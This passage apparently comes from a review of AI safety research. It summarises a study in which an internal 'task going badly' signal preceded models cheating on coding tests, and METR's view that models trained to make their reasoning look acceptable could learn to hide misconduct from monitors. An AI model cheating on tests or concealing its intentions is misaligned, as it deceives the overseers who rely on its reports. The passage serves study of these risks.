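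In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity without changing its instructions. They used everyday stories that didn't involve cheating to find a pattern of activity that represents a task going badly. In three open models, the pattern strengthened as failures accumulated, and on difficult or impossible coding tasks it rose in the turns before the model cheated. Moderately reducing it made one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less. This suggests that whether Qwen cheats depends on more than its knowledge of the task.

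When they reduced the pattern further, Qwen began to read failing tests as passing, so the same intervention can also damage a model's understanding of its situation. The results also differed between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished runs where the model cheated from runs where it solved the task honestly, but not from runs where it failed honestly. The pattern in that model may only reflect failure, and something else may determine what the model does next.

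Much of this evidence exists only because models still write down what they are doing. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, and credited OpenAI with not training the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, since such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misconduct, since it might only have learned to avoid detection.
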